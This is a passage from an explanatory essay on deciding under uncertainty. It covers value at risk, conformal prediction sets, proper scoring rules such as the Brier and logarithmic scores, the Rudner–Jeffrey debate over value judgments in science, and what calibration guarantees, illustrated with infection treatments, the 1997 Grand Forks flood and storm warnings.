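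Building too low costs far more than building too high. Building two feet above the best height wastes about $20 million, while stopping at 52 feet adds more than $400 million. But the exact best height depends on the far end of the bell curve, where the assumption of a normal distribution is weakest. A later section covers fatter tails. The calculation also assumes that a levee holds until water reaches its top, which the levee failures of 1997 suggest is optimistic.

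### Asking for a guarantee

Some decision makers have goals other than the best average outcome. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* suggests that people may find it easier to keep the risk of bad outcomes below an acceptable level than to do a full expected-loss analysis. A patient who will be treated only once may also care more about an outcome she can rely on than about the average over many patients.

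*Value at risk* at the 5% level is the largest utility that an action achieves with a probability of at least 95%. (In finance, where the measure comes from, it is a loss that the portfolio exceeds only 5% of the time.) The broad drug's value at risk is 5, because the patient does at least that well with either of the first two infections, which have a combined probability of exactly 95%. The value is 0 for supportive care and −20 for the targeted drug, so a doctor who maximises value at risk chooses the broad drug.

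This choice does not depend on how bad the outcomes are in the remaining 5% of cases. If the broad drug killed every patient with the third infection, with a utility of −1,000, its value at risk would still be 5, although its expected utility would fall to about −45. Conditional value at risk, the average utility over the worst 5% of cases, takes the severity of those outcomes into account. With the original utilities, it is −10 for the broad drug and 0 for supportive care, so a doctor who uses it would again choose supportive care. The gap between the two measures is 15 for the broad drug. Simeone describes this gap as how much worse than the guaranteed level an agent can expect to do when the guarantee fails.

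The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, also replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall* in its market-risk rules to capture "tail risk". The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* defines expected shortfall as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk, so it is another name for the conditional measure. Under the current standard, banks still test their models by comparing daily profits and losses with value at risk. That fits Gneiting's proof that no scoring function works for the conditional measure reported by itself.

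### From a prediction set to a guarantee

A *prediction set* is a set of states built to contain the true one with a stated probability. In the example, the first two infections form a 95% prediction set. Suppose the doctor chooses the treatment whose worst result within the set is best, which decision theorists call the *max-min* rule. The treatments' worst results are −20, 5 and 0, so she chooses the broad drug, whose worst result is 5.

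The broad drug's worst result for any infection in the set is 5, and the set contains the true infection at least 95% of the time, so her choice guarantees a result of at least 5 at least 95% of the time. The same reasoning works for any list of actions and any set with 95% coverage (the probability that the set contains the truth).

Simeone also proves a converse. For any action, the states in which it does at least as well as its value at risk have, by definition, a combined probability of at least 95%. They therefore form a valid prediction set, and the action's worst result within that set is at least its value at risk. So a doctor who wants the highest value at risk loses nothing by using the right set instead of the full distribution. But the right set depends on the utilities, and it leaves out the states in which the chosen action does worst. In the example, the 95% set omits the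 one infection in which the broad drug does harm.

The choice can also depend on the level of the guarantee, even when nothing about the patient changes. At 96%, the set must include all three infections, and the doctor switches to supportive care. At 70% or less, the set needs only the first infection, and she chooses the targeted drug.

A set also contains less information than the distribution it came from. As Hullman and colleagues note, it does not show which of its members are more credible. A doctor who receives only the set of two infections can't tell that one is almost three times as likely as the other or calculate an expected utility. If she treats the two infections as equally likely, she gets averages of −5, 5 and 4 and again prefers the broad drug.

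### Split conformal prediction

So far the doctor has known the true probabilities. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage from data alone, around any predictive model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, *split* conformal prediction, for a numerical outcome such as a patient's fall in blood pressure:

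1. Divide the past cases into two groups, and fit a model to the first group by any method.
2. Use the model to predict each case in the second group, the calibration group, and record the size of every error.
3. Sort the errors. With *n* calibration cases and a target of 95%, multiply *n* + 1 by 0.95, round up, and take the error at that position in the list, counting from the smallest.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

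With 99 calibration cases, the 95th smallest error sets the interval. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, her error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined list. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the interval contains her outcome.

For diagnoses and other labels, a common error score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. The prediction set then contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets.

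The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this only needs to hold conditional on the data used to fit the model, so the model may be fitted to data from a different population. But if the disease or the patients change after calibration, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee no longer holds.

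The method also has trouble with rare events, because a finite 95% interval needs at least 19 past cases. With only the 11 East Grand Forks outlooks from before the 1997 flood, the third step requires the 12th smallest of 11 errors, which doesn't exist, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval. Using the largest of the 11 errors would have given 92% coverage.

### Right on average, not for each patient

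The 95% in this guarantee is an average over all the patients who might come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. For example, if one patient in twenty is under 25 and the intervals are always right for everyone else, the overall coverage is exactly 95%. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe these sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

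No method can fully fix this without further assumptions. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had shown that if a method guarantees 95% coverage for every individual, whatever the true distribution, its intervals must have infinite average length for almost every patient whose exact profile has zero probability of recurring. The doctor has never seen another patient with exactly this age, history and blood chemistry, and no amount of data can rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at that combination.

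Weakening the requirement helps little. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage within every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of her patients. She can get it by using 99.5% intervals for everyone, because even if all the misses fell within one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. Those intervals may be extremely wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. With enough data, she can get guarantees for a limited list of groups named in advance, such as age bands. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that users of conformal methods also need to measure how far their sets fall short of coverage for each case.

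### Whether prediction sets are the right tool

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, justified the max-min rule theoretically for sets whose coverage holds only on average. In their problem, the decision maker promises a minimum utility for each patient. The promises must hold for at least 95% of patients overall, and the aim is to make the average promise as high as possible. They proved that if the decision maker knows only the sets and their coverage, max-min is the best policy under the least favourable distribution. They also proved that someone who knows the full distribution can't do better on this problem than by applying max-min to well-designed sets.

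The guarantee only has to hold on average, so the best sets give some patients more than 95% coverage and others less, depending on how much the extra coverage would reduce utility.

In a test on chest X-rays, Kiyani and colleagues used a neural network to distinguish normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, and compared ways of choosing among four actions. Maximizing expected utility with calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but resulted in no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their own method, with a 98% coverage target, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

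Much of the difference probably comes from the utilities in the test, so this is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks. For a patient with COVID-19, no treatment scored 0 and ordering more tests scored 8. For a healthy patient, doing nothing scored 10 and ordering more tests scored 4. If those are the only two possibilities, testing has the higher expected utility only when the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. Someone who thinks missing a case is a disaster would not accept these utilities.

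In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) repeated the experiment with the losses from severe mistakes multiplied by ten, which lowers that threshold to about 6%. The max-min method of Kiyani and colleagues then performed sharply worse as the permitted share of misses grew, because it doesn't account for losses outside the set. Choosing by expected loss from calibrated probabilities gave about the same average loss as the best set-based method.

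Wang and Dobriban developed that method themselves. They calculate the highest expected loss an action could have, given only that the set contains the truth with probability 1 − *α*. This is the worst loss inside the set, plus *α* times the amount by which the worst loss outside exceeds it. In the example with three infections, the broad drug has a utility of 5 inside the set and −10 outside, so its guaranteed average is 5 − 0.05 × 15 = 4.25. This is better than supportive care, which guarantees 0. But if the broad drug's utility for the third infection were below −95, the doctor would switch to supportive care, whereas under plain max-min she would never switch. On the X-rays with the higher losses, Wang and Dobriban's rule almost eliminated critical mistakes. The theory assumes correct coverage for each patient, though, and the experiments used sets whose coverage was correct only on average.

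A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for a particular action. If a policy recommends surgery for one patient in twenty, a 95% guarantee over all patients can hold even if it fails in every surgical case. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately among the patients who receive each action. This is harder than guaranteeing coverage for age groups, because changing the prediction sets changes who gets surgery. The method reduced the misses for each action on two real datasets while keeping utility competitive. It works only for a finite list of actions and may be more cautious than necessary.

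A doctor who trusts her probabilities and can assign a utility to every outcome has little reason to replace them with a set. If she especially fears one outcome, she can give it a much lower utility. Sets are more useful when the model's probabilities are doubtful and there are enough past cases for calibration, or when a hospital has to promise how often its treatment will fall below a certain standard.

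### What further information is worth

A doctor who is sure of the first infection has no reason to order a test, since no result could change her mind. With a distribution, she can work out what a test is worth before ordering it. Hullman and colleagues define the *value of information* as the expected loss of the best decision without the information minus the expected loss of the best decision with it.

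If the doctor could find out for certain which infection the patient has, she would use the targeted drug for the first infection, the broad drug for the second and supportive care for the third. Her expected utility would be 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.25. That is 2.65 more than the 5.6 she gets without a test, so no test can be worth more than 2.65.

Most tests reveal less than this. Suppose a test shows only whether the patient has the first infection, and is equally accurate for patients with and without it.

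| Accuracy of the test | Action after a positive result | Action after a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Targeted drug | Broad drug | 2.15 |
| 90% | Targeted drug | Broad drug | 1.13 |
| 80% | Supportive care | Broad drug | 0.18 |
| 70% | Supportive care | Supportive care | 0 |

A positive result from the test with 70% accuracy raises the probability of the first infection from 70% to 84%, and a negative result lowers it to 50%. Supportive care remains the best choice either way, so the test has no value for this decision.

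Waiting for a better forecast is also a kind of test, but protection may cost more later. Suppose Grand Forks could buy its protection for $100 million now or for $200 million in two weeks, after a new forecast. Today's chance of passing 52 feet is 16%. If the new forecast has a 60% chance of ruling the flood out and a 40% chance of raising its probability to 40%, the city should wait, because it would then spend an average of 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million, on protection. If the new forecast will only move the probability to 14% or 18%, the city should buy now, because it would need the protection in either case.

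Today's forecast is 16% in both cases, so a correct probability of flooding isn't enough to decide whether to wait. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, conclude that this choice depends on "probabilities of probabilities", meaning how likely the next forecast is to give each possible probability. They used real temperature forecasts to test a decision rule based on this idea, and in most settings it led to better decisions than three simpler rules. Forecasters could help by publishing how much their forecasts usually change from one issue to the next.

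## Why one forecast can serve users with different stakes

Each calculation so far has involved one decision maker with known losses, but a weather service issues the same forecast to thousands of people and rarely knows what any of them could lose. The officials, engineers and householders who used the 1997 Grand Forks outlook almost certainly had different cost-loss ratios. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) gives the example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. A builder who only has to tie down a crane might act at 10%.

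### A warning made for someone else

Suppose the probability of a damaging storm is 5%, 15%, 50% or 90%, each on a quarter of days. A storm costs each unprotected user 1 unit, so a user's cost of protection equals their cost-loss ratio. The builder's ratio is 0.1 and the city's is 0.6.

If the forecaster issues only a yes-or-no warning, the best warning for the builder goes out on the last three kinds of day. The best warning for the city goes out only on the last kind. Without any forecast, both users know only that storms occur on 40% of days, so the builder always protects and the city never does. Their average costs per day are:

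| User | No forecast | Warning fitted to the builder | Warning fitted to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (ratio 0.1) | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.200 |
| City (ratio 0.6) | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.325 |

Each user does worse by following the other's warning than by having no forecast. The city could avoid this harm by keeping records, because it would find that storms follow only 52% of the builder's warnings and would ignore them. It would then be back at 0.400, the same as with no forecast. If the forecaster instead publishes each day's probability, the builder gets 0.088 and the city gets 0.325.

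Forecasters can also adjust a published probability to suit one purpose. In the Australian Bureau of Meteorology forecasts that Loveday and colleagues studied, meteorologists did this over most of the tropics in summer. Whenever the chance of rain exceeded 34%, they raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which put a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. That may well suit people who only look at the icon. But someone who pays for protection once the chance of a thunderstorm reaches 20% would then pay for it on days when the forecaster's own estimate was 12%.

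### What holds for every loss function

*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) proves that if a predictive distribution matches the process that generates the outcomes, no other forecast based on the same information gives any user a lower expected loss. The forecaster doesn't need to know users' losses, because each user chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, and if the forecast is correct, that action also has the lowest expected loss in reality.

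The second result concerns incorrect distributions. Diebold and colleagues proved that no score can rank them in an order that is right for every possible loss function. In their example, the true distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and the other has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. A user who needs to estimate the outcome under squared error prefers the first, with an expected loss of 1 instead of 2. A user who needs to estimate the square of the outcome prefers the second. The true average of the square is 1, and the two forecasts put it at 4 and 2. (The paper writes the first forecast as N(0,2), and the example works only if the 2 is a standard deviation. With a variance of 2, the second user would be indifferent.)

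This proof needs only one pair of forecasts that two users rank differently. It rules out a single ranking that holds for every user, but some incorrect forecasts may still be better than others for everyone.

The first result applies only to forecasts based on the same information. Diebold and colleagues add that, of two correct forecasts, the one based on more information is at least as good for every user. When neither forecaster's information includes all of the other's, they write that "not much can be said".

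### Two forecasters and four kinds of day

Suppose forecaster A can't distinguish the last two kinds of day in the storm example and gives 70% for both. Forecaster B can't distinguish the first two and gives 10% for both. Both forecasters are calibrated, since storms follow A's 70% forecasts 70% of the time and B's 10% forecasts 10% of the time. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. The outcome is coded 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't.

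| | No forecast | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | All four kinds distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at ratio 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.088 |
| Average cost at ratio 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average cost at ratio 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average cost at ratio 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.129 |

The builder, whose threshold is 0.1, does better with A, while the city, whose threshold is 0.6, does better with B. B's Brier score is clearly better than A's and nearly as good as that of the forecaster who distinguishes all four kinds of day. But B's forecasts are of no use to the builder, because they never go below 10% and so he never has a reason to skip protection.

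The Brier score favours B because A's merger moves two forecasts by 20 percentage points each, while B's moves two by only 5. The score squares these errors, so its penalty for A's merger is 16 times as large. But the builder will protect whether the chance is 50% or 90%, and only the difference between 5% and 15% affects his decision.

High-stakes decisions often have low cost-loss ratios because the loss is so large. Every user with a ratio below 0.5 does at least as well with A as with B. If all users were in that range, choosing B for its better Brier score would help none of them and harm some. Of the three forecasts, only the one that distinguishes all four kinds of day is best for every user.

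### Why some scores reward honesty

The probabilities are useful to strangers only if the forecaster believes them. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) names the Brier score and the logarithmic score as the most popular strictly proper rules for events that either happen or don't.

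If a forecaster believes the chance of a storm is *p* and reports *x*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*², which equals (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports *p*.

The *logarithmic score* is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is −*p* log *x* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *x*). A small increase in *x* lowers the first term at the rate *p*/*x* and raises the second at the rate (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). These rates are equal only at *x* = *p*, so the honest report is again best.

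Other scores that look reasonable don't have this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she would do best by always claiming certainty. The *misclassification rate*, which counts how often the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. It neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration, since 51% and 99% get the same score.

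### Each proper score as an average over users

A proper score can still choose the wrong forecaster for a particular user, as in the example of A and B. A 1989 result by the statistician Mark Schervish explains why. A user with cost-loss ratio *θ* who follows the forecast has a regret of *θ* when she protects needlessly and 1 − *θ* when a storm comes and she is unprotected. Schervish showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this regret over all cost-loss ratios, and different rules weight users differently.

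The Brier score weights all ratios equally. Suppose the forecast is 70% and the storm comes. Users with ratios below 0.7 protected and have no regret. A user at 0.8 has a regret of 0.2, and one at 0.9 has a regret of 0.1. The average regret over all ratios from 0 to 1 is 0.3²/2, or 0.045. Doubling it gives 0.09, the Brier score for this forecast.

The logarithmic score weights each cost-loss ratio *θ* by 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), so a user at 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.5. The Brier score barely changes when a forecaster makes a serious mistake about a rare disaster that is cheap to protect against. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster gives it as 0.1%. A user with a ratio of 0.005 then stops protecting, and her average cost doubles from 0.005 to 0.010 of the loss a disaster would cause. The expected Brier score gets worse by less than 1%, and the expected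 logarithmic score by 25%.

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four institutions' forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinitely bad logarithmic score because of such an error. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this rule treats the error as "an unforgivable sin". His objection is reasonable for everyday forecasts, where zero may just be a rounded 0.4%. It is weaker when stakes are high, because a user who believes that a flood is impossible won't pay anything for protection.

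An evaluator can show the results for all users instead of choosing one set of weights. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduced the *Murphy diagram*, which plots a forecaster's average regret against the cost-loss ratio. In the storm example, A's curve lies above the full forecast's only for ratios between 0.5 and 0.9, and the gap is largest at 0.7. B's curve lies above it only between 0.05 and 0.15. Dimitriadis and colleagues double the regret in their version, so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score.

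If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every cost-loss user and under every proper score. In the solar flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration beat the Korean agency in this way. Its curve was also below the Belgian observatory's for nearly all ratios, but the exceptions could matter to a user whose ratio is among them. With few past cases, small gaps between curves may also be due to chance, and Ehm and colleagues add confidence bands when they plot the difference between two forecasts.

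The same problem affects point forecasts, even when the user has named a target such as the mean or the 90% quantile. Many different scores reward forecasters for reporting the same target, and Ehm and colleagues show that each is a mixture of simpler scores, one for each decision. For a quantile, those decisions are bets on whether the outcome will exceed some threshold. The ranking of two forecasters of the same quantile can therefore depend on which thresholds the score weights most.

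### Measuring how much one forecast can beat another

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of information is at least as useful as another in every decision problem. His ordering applies to calibrated forecasters and leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) extends the comparison to forecasters who may be miscalibrated and measures how much more useful one is than another.

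Their *informativeness gap* is the largest advantage in average payoff that one forecaster can offer over another in any decision problem, if users take both at face value. To keep the gap finite, they consider only problems in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. By their formula, A's maximum advantage over B is 0.025, for a user at 0.1, and B's maximum advantage over A is 0.1, for a user at 0.7. These are twice the cost differences in the storm example because the limit allows somewhat higher stakes. Since both gaps are above zero, neither forecaster is best for everyone.

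A miscalibrated forecast can be better than a calibrated one for every user. In an example from Feng and colleagues, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is perfectly calibrated. The other gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right. On the remaining days she gives 49% or 51%, but it rains slightly more often when she says 49% than when she says 51%. No user would do better with the first forecaster, whatever decision they face.

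But being informative doesn't always make up for miscalibration. Suppose a third forecaster gives 0% when the true chance is 10%, and 100% when it is 90%. A user with a ratio of 0.05 would protect every day under the constant 50% forecast, at a cost of 0.05 a day. With the third forecaster, she would go unprotected on half the days and pay an average of 0.075 a day.

Feng and colleagues also tested four large language models as forecasters of weather and Bitcoin prices. For most pairs of models, one was at least as good as the other in every decision problem, within a very small tolerance. So although Diebold and colleagues proved that users can disagree about which forecaster is better, such disagreement may be uncommon in practice, at least among similar models. But the tolerance in Feng's test is relative to the size of the possible loss. For a user whose protection costs a thousandth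 of that loss, a small gap between two models could exceed her whole budget for protection.

The same experiments tested six common methods for correcting miscalibrated probabilities. Several of these often made forecasts less useful for some decisions even while reducing the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, a method that replaces similar forecasts with their average can improve calibration but erase a distinction that some user needs, as B's 10% forecast does for the builder.

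### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting hypotheses

Philosophers of science had a version of this argument in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that its probability is high enough. Rudner argued that the probability required depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work as scientists.

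Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this argument to reject its own premise. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a veterinarian may want to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence could easily be strong enough to justify vaccinating the monkey but not the child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it can't be right for both users. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give both users the same probability and let each decide, instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses.

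Jeffrey's vaccine example has the same structure as the storm warnings, and the cost-loss rule gives each user a precise threshold. If the chance of active virus is 1%, a physician who tolerates at most 0.01% rejects the batch, and a veterinarian who tolerates 5% uses it. The result of Diebold and colleagues supports Jeffrey's view, since a correct probability is best for both users given the same information. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives probabilities to hypotheses, would be hard to put into practice, and doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

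### Is stating a probability also a judgment of value?

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, though he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view.

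Jeffrey seems right that a forecaster can be 30% confident of a storm without accepting any further claim about her confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, she also has no reason to report any other probability. But Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to the work that precedes the forecast. The forecasters at Grand Forks, for instance, relied on an extrapolated rating curve. Before they could give any probability, they had to decide whether to spend another month checking the curve, and that decision depended on how much harm an error could do.

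Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by examining how scientists have to report their beliefs. Advisers often can't report them exactly and must convert them into the report's categories. Australian thunderstorm outlooks, for example, use "nil thunderstorm" for chances below about 10%, "thunderstorms possible" from there to about 30%, and "thunderstorms likely" above that. A meteorologist who is confident that the chance is 8% can apply the rule mechanically, but one who can only put it somewhere between 5% and 15% has to choose between "nil" and "possible". It is hard to see how she could choose without considering which mistake would be worse for the emergency services that receive the outlook.

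Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replied that scientists can always make a weaker claim. If they can't defend a single probability, they can give a range, an order of magnitude or only the direction of an effect. If they can't defend any of these, they can say that they don't know. He cites guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge and recommends a kind of statement for each. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require a probability in every case.

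The philosopher Heather Douglas had objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz accepts this for some statements, but argues that scientists can keep weakening their claims until the claims are as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns. Policymakers rely on such facts every day without asking how sure the scientists are. Betz considers any remaining doubt irrelevant to the decision.

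This helps forecasters avoid error, but it can deprive users of a great deal of information. In February 1997, forecasters could have said beyond reasonable doubt that a crest of 54 feet at Grand Forks was possible. A city deciding whether to spend $100 million needs to know whether the chance is nearer 1% or 20%. A forecaster with a rough estimate of 16% has to choose between giving that figure, which is useful but may be wrong, and making a safe statement that may be useless. How precise she should be depends on what users would do with each, so she has to consider their stakes after all. Betz could answer that she should report the rough estimate along with its weaknesses. That is probably the best policy, but she still has to decide which weaknesses are worth mentioning.

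Scientists also influence decisions before they estimate anything. A talk at the AAP 2026 Conference, a philosophy meeting, used the IPCC's reports to argue that scientists help choose which policies, states of the world and outcomes are worth considering. If scientists choose to forecast a flood's height and not its duration, even a perfect distribution for the height may be little help to a town whose levees fail when the water stays high for a week.

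### What is left of Jeffrey's division of labour

Jeffrey's proposal works well for the last step of the process. Once a forecaster has a reasonably definite probability for an event that users care about, she should report it and let them decide what to do. She doesn't need to know whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey, and if she adjusted the probability to suit one use, she would mislead people who need it for the other.

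It holds up less well for the choice between imperfect forecasts. Suppose a weather service can afford to develop only one of the two storm forecasts. Both A and B would be calibrated and honestly reported, but choosing B would help the city and hurt the builder. If the service picks B because of its Brier score, it has given equal weight to all cost-loss ratios, perhaps without noticing. The logarithmic score uses other weights, though B also does better on it in this case. The same applies to training a model by minimizing one of these scores, since a model with limited capacity will make its finest distinctions where they improve the score most.

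Loveday and colleagues recommend choosing a proper score whose weights reflect the decision thresholds that matter most to users. To do this, the forecaster has to learn something about the users, but much less than a full list of their losses. For example, knowing that most users have ratios below 0.5 is enough for a service to choose A.

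## What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on a forecast

Forecasters A and B in the storm example were both calibrated, but B's forecasts didn't help the builder. Calibration still guarantees that a user who has only the forecast can't do better than to act as if it were true, and that their average loss will be what they calculated in advance.

### Calibration for events and for whole distributions

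A forecaster of a yes-or-no event is calibrated if, for every probability *p* she states, the event happens in a fraction *p* of the cases where she states it. In symbols, P(event | forecast = *p*) = *p*. With more than two outcomes, the condition applies to the whole list of probabilities. Suppose a model gives some patients a 70% chance of one infection, 25% of a second and 5% of a third. Among all patients with exactly that forecast, 70% must have the first infection, 25% the second and 5% the third. Simeone calls this *distribution calibration*.

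Machine-learning researchers usually check a weaker property, *confidence calibration*, which covers only the label with the highest predicted probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct.

Forecasts of river crests need a different check, because a forecaster may never issue the same distribution twice. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. Under the 12 March outlook for Grand Forks, a crest of 39.0 feet would have a PIT of 0.75. If every year's distribution is right, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many years. Diebold and colleagues proposed checking this with a histogram. Peaks at both ends mean the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in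 the middle means they are too wide. For example, if a forecaster uses bell curves with a standard deviation of 3 feet when the standard deviation of her errors is 5 feet, about 32% of crests fall outside her 90% intervals. A flat histogram doesn't prove the forecasts are right, because opposite errors in different kinds of year can cancel out.

### How the bins affect the measured error

The usual way to check the calibration of event probabilities is a *reliability diagram*. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

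The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance between the two values in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |observed frequency in bin *k* − average forecast in bin *k*|

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the forecasts are grouped into bins. Suppose the event happens after 50 of 100 forecasts of 60% and after 80 of 100 forecasts of 70%. If each forecast value has its own bin, the forecast differs from the observed frequency by 10 percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 0.10. If all 200 forecasts share one bin, the average forecast is 65% and the event happened 130 times, also 65%, so the ECE is zero.

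Very narrow bins can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If every bin contains a single case, a calibrated forecast of 70% differs from the outcome by 0.3 when the event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't, or 0.42 on average. Simeone notes that no choice of bins can both average out the noise and show where the errors are. Analysts can instead order the cases by forecast and plot the running total of outcomes minus forecasts, which stays near zero if the forecaster is calibrated.

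Guo and colleagues also describe the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, for high-risk uses where the worst error matters more than the average one. This measure too depends on how the bins are chosen, and the largest gap can easily come from a bin with very few cases.

### Why users can take a calibrated forecast at face value

Zhao, Kim and colleagues proved the two guarantees in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021), and Simeone restates them with a short proof. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell apart cases that received the same one, so they take the same action in all of them. Because the forecaster is calibrated, outcomes in those cases occur exactly as often as she stated. The actual average loss from any action across those cases therefore equals the expected loss calculated from the forecast, so the action with the lowest expected loss also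 has the lowest average loss. This is true for every forecast she gives, so no other policy that uses only the forecast does better overall.

Zhao and colleagues call the two guarantees "no regret" and "accurate loss estimation". The second matters because users often learn the outcomes late or never. A hospital that loses touch with many of its patients can't check its average loss afterwards, but it can use a calibrated model to estimate that loss beforehand.

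The converse of the theorem also holds. If a forecaster is miscalibrated, at least one user could do better by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) credit this result to Foster and Vohra (1998).

A forecaster can meet these guarantees without being well informed. In the storm example, a forecaster who gives the overall frequency, 40%, every day is perfectly calibrated, but the builder and the city pay as much on average as they would with no forecast. Both can calculate their costs correctly, and neither could make better use of her forecast, but they learn nothing from it about any particular day.

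Her ECE is also zero, so the ECE is a poor measure for choosing between forecasters. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on the Brier and logarithmic scores, which penalize uninformative forecasts, and uses the ECE as a secondary check.

### What a miscalibrated forecast costs

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 2% in cases where it happens 10% of the time. The table shows average costs as a share of *L*, the loss when the event happens and no protection is in place.

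| User's cost-loss ratio | Action on a 2% forecast | Cost the user calculates | Actual cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Protect | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | Don't protect | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | Don't protect | 2% | 10% | 10% |

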